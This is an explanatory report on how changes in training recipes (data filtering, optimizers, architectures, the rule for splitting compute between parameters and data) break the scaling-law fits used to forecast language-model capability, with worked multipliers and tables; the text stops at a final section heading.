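# How changes in training recipes break the scaling fits used to forecast AI capability

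## What a scaling fit assumes and how it can break

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. As training compute grows, a model's prediction error falls smoothly, and researchers fit curves to that fall. Such a curve, called a scaling fit, lets a developer estimate how good a model will be from models trained with much less compute. Forecasters combine these curves with projections of future compute to estimate what AI systems will be able to do some years from now.

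A fit describes models that share a training recipe, meaning everything about training except the amount of compute, including the data, architecture, optimizer, any teacher models, and the sequence of training stages. Developers change their recipes often, but most changes are too small to matter to a forecast. A regime change is a change large enough that a fit made before it mispredicts models trained after it. Several possible regime changes have arrived close together since 2024: better filtered and synthetic data, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), mixture-of-experts architectures (in which each token passes through only part of the network), and reinforcement learning for reasoning (which rewards a model when its reasoning leads to an answer that passes a check). The effect of each on a forecast depends on which part of the fit it changes.

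### The loss law and the count of compute

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and described the final loss of each as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the inherent unpredictability of the text. A/N^α is the penalty for using a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two penalties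 make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters or more data can remove.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published plot and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original team's optimizer had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed coefficients added further error. The published fit implied an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new fit gives about 20, which matches the ratio the original team used to train Chinchilla.

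Compute enters through a second formula, C ≈ 6ND. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by counting operations. Running one token forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N. That makes 6N per token and 6ND for a run of D tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The count leaves out the embedding layers and the part of the attention computation that grows with context length. That part of attention is small as long as the network is wide compared with the context length.

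For a given C, there is one best split between N and D. With that split, the two formulas combine into one, in which the reducible loss falls as C^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β). *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) puts γ at 0.178 for the Chinchilla data. With the refitted coefficients, the best split at 10^21 FLOP is roughly 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, and the total loss is about 2.31, of which only 0.49 is reducible.

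Even within one recipe, the law is approximate. It adds the two penalties, so it predicts the same benefit from extra data for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) measured the interaction directly and found that enlarging model and data together lowers the loss by more than the additive law predicts. On the paper's own grid of training runs, the additive law missed three held-out runs near 10^22 FLOP by 5.2% on average, compared with 0.7% for a version that raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power. On the refitted Chinchilla numbers, a 5% error would be about a third of the reducible loss left at that scale. So when a new model lands a few per cent off the curve, the first explanation to consider is the shape of the curve, and only then a change in recipe.

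### From compute to a capability score

Loss per token means little to anyone outside the field, so forecasters go further. They predict loss from compute, use the loss to predict scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), and combine scores from many benchmarks into one overall index.

The link from compute to loss assumes that the whole recipe stays fixed, usually including the ratio of tokens to parameters. It also assumes that researchers tune the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, equally well throughout, which matters a great deal for small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted models of 4 to 34 million parameters and could see no scaling law when they tried 4 hyperparameter settings per model size. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably, and an accurate fit took 256.

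The link from loss to score depends heavily on the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training), plotting loss on ordinary text against loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Replacing a transformer, the standard architecture, with Mamba, a quite different design, barely moved it, and model size and optimizer settings also had little effect. Anyone using this link therefore assumes above all that the training data stays the same. They also assume no change in the text used to measure loss or in the way researchers put the questions to the model.

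The last step, converting scores to an index, assumes that models differ mainly along one dimension and that a benchmark is equally hard for all models of the same overall ability.

The link from loss to accuracy is weaker than the link from compute to loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the reason on multiple-choice tests, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. Scoring starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. The next step compares the correct answer only with the other answer options, and after it the share of questions above that threshold fell to 40%. Marking the result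 as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option out of four a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong options, at 0.2 each, but incorrectly if all of it is on one of them. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. A forecast of accuracy therefore needs to predict how probability moves among the wrong answers as models grow, which the loss law does not describe. Averaging over many questions does not cancel the effect, because a shift between two wrong options changes the score only when one of them was close to being the model's top choice.

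In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance was noisy, stayed flat, jumped suddenly, or worsened over at least part of the range.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted accuracy Q directly to compute C, without first predicting the loss. They used −log Q = A/C^α, with separate coefficients for each benchmark. They fitted runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, though by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They also found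 that the direct fit worked better than going through the loss, because a two-step forecast compounds the errors of both steps. This is good evidence that accuracy can be predictable over a small increase in compute when the data mix and token ratio are fixed. It is weaker evidence that the forecast would survive a change of recipe, because a direct fit still depends on everything that affects the link from compute to loss and the link from loss to accuracy. When a direct fit fails, there is also no intermediate loss to show which link changed.

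Combining benchmarks into an index raises a different problem, because few models have results on the same tests, and easy tests stop distinguishing models once most score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, handles this with a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model a capability c and every benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and sets the expected score at 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. A single statistical fit estimates all these numbers. This works because some models have results on both old and new tests. Their scores show how much harder the new tests are, which links models that share no test. The pool had 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A benchmark's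 slope determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes its difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a rise from 140 to 150 on the index lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same gain looks much larger on ARC-AGI.

The fit behind the ECI uses no information about compute or release dates, so any relation between the index and compute is an empirical finding. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that reducing capability to a single dimension is a simplification. In their data, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A training recipe aimed at the skills that benchmarks cover will raise the index more than it raises other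 capabilities.

### Five ways for a fit to fail

A natural measure of a recipe change is the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) calls this the compute-equivalent gain and estimates it by looking for cases in which a smaller model with some improvement beats a larger model without it. The ratio of their training compute is a lower bound on the multiplier. Effective compute is actual compute times the multiplier, relative to some reference recipe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 at roughly 10,000-fold in actual compute and at 100,000- to a million-fold in effective compute.

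That conversion uses the same figure for progress at every scale. Whether this is valid depends on which of five ways the fit has broken.

1. The coefficient changes. The new recipe cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale. On logarithmic axes the line moves down and keeps its slope.

2. The exponent changes. The line becomes steeper or shallower, so the new recipe's advantage grows or shrinks with compute.

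3. The ceiling changes, meaning the level at which the fit flattens. For a benchmark score this is an upper limit, which can lie below 100% if some questions have faulty answer keys. For loss it is the floor E. The floor is partly a matter of recipe, since a model trained on one kind of text can get only so far in predicting another, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues accordingly estimate it separately for each training set.

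4. The link between loss and capability changes, so that two models with equal loss get different scores. The 2025 re-analysis by Lourie, Hu and Cho contains a neat case. Models trained on two different web collections, C4 and RedPajama, fell on the same curve for HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, when the loss came from C4 text. When it came from program code the curves separated, and the models trained on C4 scored much better even at a worse loss.

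5. The recipe adds an input that the fit does not count. The formula 6ND covers one model's passage through its own training tokens. It does not cover the compute that went into a teacher model, or into generating synthetic text, or into long reasoning at the moment of answering. A model that draws on these sits above the old curve even if the curve would be right for the total. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their estimates of efficiency for this reason.

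A single new recipe can do several of these at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributed a faster rise in its index to reasoning models and noted that inference compute, reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning had all increased within the same few months.

The difference between coefficient and exponent also matters for fits that predict a capability index directly from compute. Ho and colleagues model capability as a slope times the logarithm of compute, plus an intercept that rises as algorithms improve. They hold the slope constant, but say that progress could well change it too and that they lack the data to test this. Their slope estimates from three generations of Meta's Llama models were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. A gain of 0.3 on their scale is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 4.5 with the largest of these slopes and about 12 with the smallest.

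### What small runs can detect

Suppose an old recipe has reducible loss kC^−0.10, where C is compute, and a new recipe cuts k by 20%. To match the new recipe at compute C, the old one needs compute C′ such that kC′^−0.10 = 0.8kC^−0.10, so C′/C = 0.8^−10, or about 9.3. This ratio doesn't depend on C, so the compute multiplier is the same for a laptop experiment as for the largest run in the world.

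The multiplier is large for a modest gain in loss because the curve is so flat that even a small drop in loss requires a large increase in compute. The multiplier is also sensitive to the exponent. With the exponent of 0.178 from the Chinchilla data, the same 20% cut would give a multiplier of only 3.5.

If the new recipe instead raises the exponent from 0.10 to 0.11, with the two curves crossing at 10^21 FLOP, matching the recipes again gives C′/C = (C/10^21)^0.1. The multiplier is 1 at the crossing, 2.5 at 10^25 and 4.0 at 10^27, and it keeps rising with compute. These figures use the new recipe's compute, C, as the reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the multiplier as a function of the old recipe's compute, which gives 2.3 at 10^25.

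Lowering the loss floor, E, has a different effect from the other changes. Suppose the reducible loss at 10^21 FLOP is 0.49, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, and the new recipe lowers E by 0.05 without changing k or the exponent.

| Compute of the new recipe (FLOP) | Multiplier, k cut by 20% | Multiplier, exponent 0.11 | Multiplier, floor lower by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 9.3 | 0.63 | 1.9 |
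| 10^21 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 10^23 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| 10^25 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 19 |
| 10^27 | 9.3 | 4.0 | about 180 |

With the lower floor, the multiplier becomes infinite at about 10^31 FLOP in this example, because beyond that point no amount of compute lets the old recipe match the new one.

Suppose a laboratory tests the new recipe with runs at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. If k has fallen by 20%, the loss drops by 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. These drops are large by the field's standards, and any one of them is enough to place the new curve if the exponent has not changed. If the exponent has instead risen to 0.11, the new recipe is worse by 0.014 at 10^20, equal at 10^21, and better by 0.009 at 10^22. A team that tested only below 10^21 FLOP would conclude that the recipe was slightly harmful and drop it.

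Even a curve fitted through many small runs can leave the exponent too uncertain to compare two recipes. Besiroglu and colleagues had 240 runs and still report standard errors of about 0.02 on both α and β. If those errors were independent, they would leave an error of about 0.007 on the compute exponent, and about 0.01 on the difference between two recipes measured this way. That is as large as the change from 0.10 to 0.11 that the laboratory is looking for. Pairing the runs carefully would reduce the error below this rough estimate, but measuring a slope would still require a wide range of compute, which is expensive.

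Poor hyperparameter tuning biases a scaling fit in one direction. In the 2026 experiments of Lourie and colleagues, 7.9% of random hyperparameter settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A careless search therefore hurts the smallest models most, which steepens the fitted line and makes the recipe appear to gain more from scale than it does. A forecaster could easily mistake this for a better exponent.

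The floor is even harder to estimate from small runs. When the same team fitted the law to independent samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied so widely. This affected the team's comparison of two placements of the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a transformer in a workable range. Placing them before each sub-layer gave lower loss over the sizes tested. Fits with a separate floor for each design predicted that placing them after would give lower loss at scales beyond any the team had trained, while fits with a shared floor predicted that placing them before would remain better at every scale. Both versions predicted the loss of the largest models the team trained about equally well.

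## Efficiency gains that change with scale

Developers sized GPT-3 and several later models with a scaling fit that turned out to be wrong. The fit, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, gave a rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a different rule in 2022, and their model Chinchilla beat larger models trained with similar compute.

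### Two rules for dividing compute

Under the 2020 rule, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Under the 2022 rule, both grow as C^0.50. With 100 times as much compute, the 2020 rule makes the model 29 times as large but uses only 3.5 times as many tokens, while the 2022 rule multiplies both by ten. At 10^23 FLOP, the 2020 rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens.

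In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues found out why the rules differ. They reproduced the 2020 set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, got a parameter exponent of 0.84, and then corrected one factor at a time.

- Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. The 2020 count left this layer out, which understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.
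- Shortening the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. The 2020 warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for the small models was close to the ideal length of the whole run, or beyond it.
- Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size brought it to 0.50.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected that the 2020 team had not matched the learning rate decay to the length of each run. Matching the two lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final value of 0.50 came from runs with no decay.

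Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two scaling laws to how the 2020 team counted parameters. That team left out the embedding layers, which store a vector for each token in the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model but very little of a large one. Pearce and Song simulated models of the sizes used in 2020, assuming the Chinchilla loss law was true and leaving out the embeddings. They got an exponent of 0.74 with the original Chinchilla coefficients and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

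The two explanations can be reconciled because they address different figures. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to account for their batch size. Porian and colleagues explain the raw figure, and Pearce and Song explain the adjusted one. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence, with over 900 real training runs, but both teams found errors that distort the results for small models most and so change the slope of the fitted line.

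These were errors in the fit, and correcting them did not change the relation between loss, parameters and data. In practice, though, developers started training smaller models on more text. A curve of loss against compute fitted to models that followed the 2020 rule therefore mispredicts the loss of models built after 2022.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) derives a formula for the compute multiplier that developers gained by switching rules. The multiplier is about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, so a laboratory comparing the two rules at that scale would have seen no difference worth acting on. It rises to about 1.2 at 10^20, 7 at 10^23 and 46 at 10^25.

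### Training past the compute-optimal point

Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but developers also pay to run their models. A smaller model needs less compute per token, which saves money whenever someone uses it and saves compute during reinforcement learning, when the model generates a great deal of text. Developers therefore train small models on far more data than Chinchilla's ratio implies. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from 1 to more than 50 times that ratio, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts frontier models at up to 100 times.

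If the refitted Chinchilla law holds so far from the optimum, it gives a rough estimate of the extra compute needed to train a smaller model to the same loss. At 10 times the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters, a model needs 1.6 times as much training compute as the compute-optimal model but has only 40% as many parameters. At 100 times the ratio, it needs 5.4 times the compute and has 24% of the parameters. In that case, the compute saved at inference exceeds the extra training compute once the model has processed about 17 times as many tokens as the compute-optimal model would have trained on, which a widely used model can easily do.

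On a chart of capability against training compute, overtrained models sit below the compute-optimal curve. If every developer overtrained by the same factor, the curve would shift down without changing slope. But if developers moved from the recommended ratio of training data to parameters to 100 times that ratio while frontier compute grew 1,000-fold, the exponent measured across their models would fall from 0.178 to about 0.135. A forecaster would then wrongly conclude that compute had become less productive. Fitting parameters and data as separate variables avoids this mistake, but many developers no longer publish either number.

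### Algorithmic progress as a growing multiplier

Researchers usually describe algorithmic progress as a compute multiplier that grows at a constant rate. Effective compute is C·e^(gt), where C is physical compute, t is years since a reference date and g is the rate of progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated g from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 0.99 a year, and the multiplier for the whole period about 22,000.

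This formula lets better algorithms shift the scaling curve but not change its slope. The team also tried versions in which the exponents improved as well. The fitted rates of change were tiny, and a version in which only the exponents improved predicted held-out models no better than versions with no progress. The team judged the effect negligible and left it out.

Historical data are badly suited to that test, however, because training compute rose while algorithms improved. This makes a multiplier that grows with compute hard to distinguish from one that grows with time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses the switch from LSTMs to transformers as an example. LSTMs are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and were standard before the transformer. Suppose the field switched in 2018 and then changed only scale until 2025, and that the transformer's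 advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale. The usual method would measure tenfold algorithmic progress over those seven years, even though no algorithm had improved after the switch.

The formula also treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 estimate, discusses researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Developers do appear to differ widely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds differences of up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability. It attributes only a 7.5-fold gain to progress shared across the field, over a period in which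 frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold.

Published estimates of the annual gain vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Those that Epoch AI collected for pretraining have central values from 3× to 20× a year, and their error bars together run from about 1.1× to 300×. Ho's guess, which includes later training stages, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute, and finds that this compute halves every two months. This method measures how fast others can catch up with a level somebody has already reached, and it counts distillation as algorithmic progress unless the analyst removes distilled models.

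### Testing the gains at several scales

Gundlach and colleagues trained models to find out where the 22,000-fold gain had come from. They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The gains were modest:

- AdamW, the standard optimizer, was worth 1.87 times over plain gradient descent.
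- Moving the normalization layers to before each sub-layer was worth 1.87 times.
- Rotary position encoding, a way of telling the network where each token stands, was worth 1.44 times over the original method.
- The newer SwiGLU activation function was worth 1.17 times.
- Changes to the learning-rate schedule were worth less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes predicted a combined gain of 3.43 times, but a transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute as one with all four in place. An estimate that multiplies separately published improvements will be too high. At this scale, moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9 times. Adding estimates from the literature for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers raised this to about 76 times, which is a factor of about 290 short of 22,000.

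The team then looked for the missing gain at larger scales. They trained LSTMs and two kinds of transformer over a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and fitted the loss above a floor of 1.9:

- LSTM: 39.7·C^−0.067
- Transformer in the style of 2017: 74.9·C^−0.089
- Modern transformer: 86.2·C^−0.093

Most of the change in the exponent came with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. The team treats the later improvements as independent of scale, which is fair over the range they tested. But even the small difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 adds up over a long extrapolation. The printed coefficients give the modern transformer no advantage over the older one at 10^15 FLOP and an advantage of about 2.2 times at 10^23.

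At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the estimated compute frontier in 2023, moving from the LSTM to a transformer built to the 2020 rule gives an estimated 352-fold efficiency gain. Switching to Chinchilla's rule multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all the scale-independent changes together multiply it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of it comes from the two changes whose value grows with compute. An earlier version of the calculation gave 6,930. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) used that version to compare rates of progress and found that the scale-independent part grew at only 0.09 a year, against 0.99 in the 2024 estimate.

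The experiments are good evidence that the slopes differ over the range the team trained. The size of the gain at the frontier is much less certain, because the LSTM runs stopped near 10^17 FLOP and the estimate extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond them. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the fit still anchored at 10^16 FLOP, gives a total gain ranging from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning LSTMs at scale than transformers, so a better LSTM recipe might narrow the gap.

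Epoch AI also objects that efficiency gains dependent on growing compute cannot explain why capabilities improved in the year before February 2026, when training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data probably explains more of that improvement.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) works out what follows if the result holds. It uses the first version of the results, in which efficiency at the compute frontier rose 21,400-fold. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that gain would still have come from the switch to transformers. The piece also argues that Gundlach and colleagues understate the effect, since the advantage of mixture-of-experts models probably grows with scale too.

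Patel and Han also found slow progress at small scale in new experiments on a later period. They trained public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years, with compute budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Changes to the model recipe, from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2, raised efficiency by a factor of 3.7 over six years, or 1.24 a year. Better data raised it considerably more, and the combined gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, about half the 2024 estimate. This low figure is consistent with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, since the period begins after the switch to transformers. The experiments did not measure how much the same recipes would raise efficiency at 10^25 FLOP.

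Patel and Han point out that a compute multiplier also misses much of what model research achieved. Large training runs can fail in ways that small ones do not, such as when gradients explode or memory runs out. Many innovations prevent these failures but do little for a small model. If the old recipe cannot train a large model at all, no amount of compute would let it match the new one, so the multiplier is undefined.

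### Optimizers whose advantage may shrink

A multiplier can also fall with scale, and new optimizers are the best-studied case. An optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the parameters. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP use the structure of whole parameter matrices. Developers of these newer optimizers have often claimed that they train models up to twice as fast.

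Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. They tuned every optimizer carefully, including AdamW, and measured how many tokens each needed to reach a given loss. The best alternatives were 1.4 times faster than AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. Many claims of a twofold gain came from comparisons with weak baselines. Tuning the learning rate alone made a commonly used AdamW baseline up to twice as fast.

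If the decline continued in a straight line on logarithmic axes, the advantage would be gone at about 3 billion parameters. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the decline need not continue. It gives rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters during training) as a model grows. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed close to 1.4 times faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

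The disagreement is unresolved. Wen and colleagues report the 1.1 figure for models trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, while Qiu and colleagues studied compute-optimal training, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference. Kimi K2's developers trained the model, which has about a trillion parameters, with a Muon variant. This suggests they expected some advantage to remain at scale, but it doesn't show how much the optimizer sped up training, if at all.

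Small errors in loss make such trends hard to establish, since Qiu and colleagues note that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. Estimates of the efficiency gain also depend on the assumed loss floor. In *LeRoPE* (2026), a transformer that learns part of its position encoding reached a lower loss than the baseline at every scale tested. Fits with floors from 0.3 to 1.0 all matched the baseline runs to within 0.006, but the estimated efficiency multipliers varied by up to 0.14. Some fell below 1, which would mean that the model with the lower loss was less efficient.

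### Effective compute at a stated scale

In the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, setting the LSTM's loss equal to that of the 2017-style transformer gives an efficiency multiplier proportional to C^0.33, where C is the transformer's compute. A single multiplier can therefore mislead when applied at a different scale.

| Compute of the transformer (FLOP) | Times more compute an LSTM would need |
|---|---|
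| 10^15 | 6.5 |
| 10^17 | 29 |
| 10^19 | 130 |
| 10^21 | 600 |
| 10^23 | 2,700 |

The experiments reach only a little beyond the first row, so the later figures are extrapolations from the fitted curves. If a researcher measures a multiplier of 6.5 at 10^15 FLOP and applies it to a run of 10^23 FLOP, the resulting estimate of effective compute is about 420 times too low. An analyst who applies the frontier multiplier of 2,700 to a small laboratory working at 10^19 FLOP overstates the laboratory's effective compute 20-fold.

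The choice of reference recipe matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with the same design. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer, which the researchers assume is half as efficient at every scale. A figure for effective compute therefore means little without the reference recipe and the scale at which the multiplier was measured. This is a practical problem for companies that use effective compute in their safety policies.

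Some forecasters still use the single growing multiplier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that a rising exponent would not change its results, because it has the same effect as faster growth in compute investment. This works while compute grows steadily. If compute rises 4.5-fold a year, the multiplier in the table rises by 64% a year, which a formula based on time can describe. But if compute stops growing, the multiplier also stops growing, while the formula still predicts progress.

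*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme model of this dependence on scale, in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until compute catches up. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing, which made such algorithms the most useful. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for improvements that work at a fixed scale, and past data contain little evidence about how many they would find.

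## Better data: filtering, deduplication and synthetic text

Patel and Han found that, at small scale, efficiency gained more from better data than from six years of changes to the model. Most developers start from similar web text, so this gain comes from what they remove, rewrite and add. The loss law includes the number of training tokens but not their content. Changing the data can therefore alter any of the law's five fitted numbers. It can also raise benchmark scores without a matching fall in loss.

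### From web pages to training tokens

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues built 23 training sets from about 3 trillion tokens of lightly processed English web pages in the RedPajama-v2 collection. They trained more than 2,000 models on these sets.

Filtering removes whole pages. The team first dropped pages with offensive content, then pages that looked like junk because they contained placeholder text, stray program code or an odd mix of characters. For some versions of the data, they then selected pages by average sentence length or by PageRank, a score of how well linked a page is. Only about 1% of the original text, roughly 30 billion tokens, remained at the end of the pipeline.

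Deduplication removes exact and near copies of pages, both of which are common on the web. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so a standard shortcut called MinHash splits each page into overlapping pairs of words and reduces these to a signature of, in this case, 256 numbers. The share of numbers that two signatures have in common estimates how much the pages' word pairs overlap, and an index finds likely matches without a full comparison. The team linked pages whose similarity reached a threshold, set between 0.7 and 1.0, and kept only the page in each linked cluster with the lowest loss under a language model.

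Rewriting replaces a page with a new text based on it. The team used Mistral 7B, a small instruction-following model, to turn pages into Wikipedia-style articles, lists of questions and answers, or textbooks. For the textbooks, the model wrote an outline from the page and then chapters from the outline, which meant that much of the content came from the model rather than the page. The team trained on rewritten text alone and on mixtures that were one third or two thirds rewritten text. Training on rewritten text passes on some of what the rewriting model learned, so the method is related to distillation.

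### Exponents that depend on the data

The models trained on filtered data had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to 40 billion tokens. Those trained on rewritten data had up to 3 billion parameters and used up to 200 billion tokens. No model was trained on the same text twice. The team fitted the loss law separately for each training set, measuring loss on outside text, mostly from the Pile, a collection of books, papers, web pages and other sources.

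In the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, the exponent changed much only when the architecture did, but here changing the data was enough. Removing offensive pages raised the exponent on parameters, α, from 0.35 to 0.43 and lowered the exponent on tokens, β, from 0.25 to 0.20. Loss then fell faster as models grew but more slowly as the amount of training text increased. These changes partly cancel in the combined exponent for compute, γ, which fell from 0.147 to 0.136. Rewriting pages as questions and answers had a similar effect, raising α from 0.38 to 0.47 and lowering β from 0.32 to 0.29.

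The coefficients also tended to be higher when the exponents were higher, which counteracts the exponents' effect on loss. Across the filtered sets, the rank correlation was 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. Datasets whose loss fell faster with scale therefore tended to start from a higher loss, which makes curves cross. Some of this correlation probably comes from the fitting, because over a limited range, raising the exponent and the coefficient together gives almost the same curve.

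In an appendix, the team fitted the law to 299 combinations of training set and test set. In 59% of these fits, the floor E came out below 0.1, which is far too low for natural text. The failure rate was 82% for fits with fewer than 30 runs and 26% for those with more than 45. Adding a penalty that pulled E towards a value estimated from word statistics cut the failure rate to 3.3%. The other parameters still differed between datasets, which is good evidence that data changes the exponents.

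The exact values of the exponents are less certain, partly because every model was trained with the same peak learning rate regardless of size, and Porian and colleagues had found that tuning such settings for each size noticeably changes a fitted exponent. No theory reliably predicts the exponents either, so a forecaster has to measure them again for each new dataset. One proposal ties them to how quickly word frequency falls from common words to rare ones, but across these datasets that measure had a correlation of only −0.37 with α and almost none with β.

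### Projections far beyond the runs

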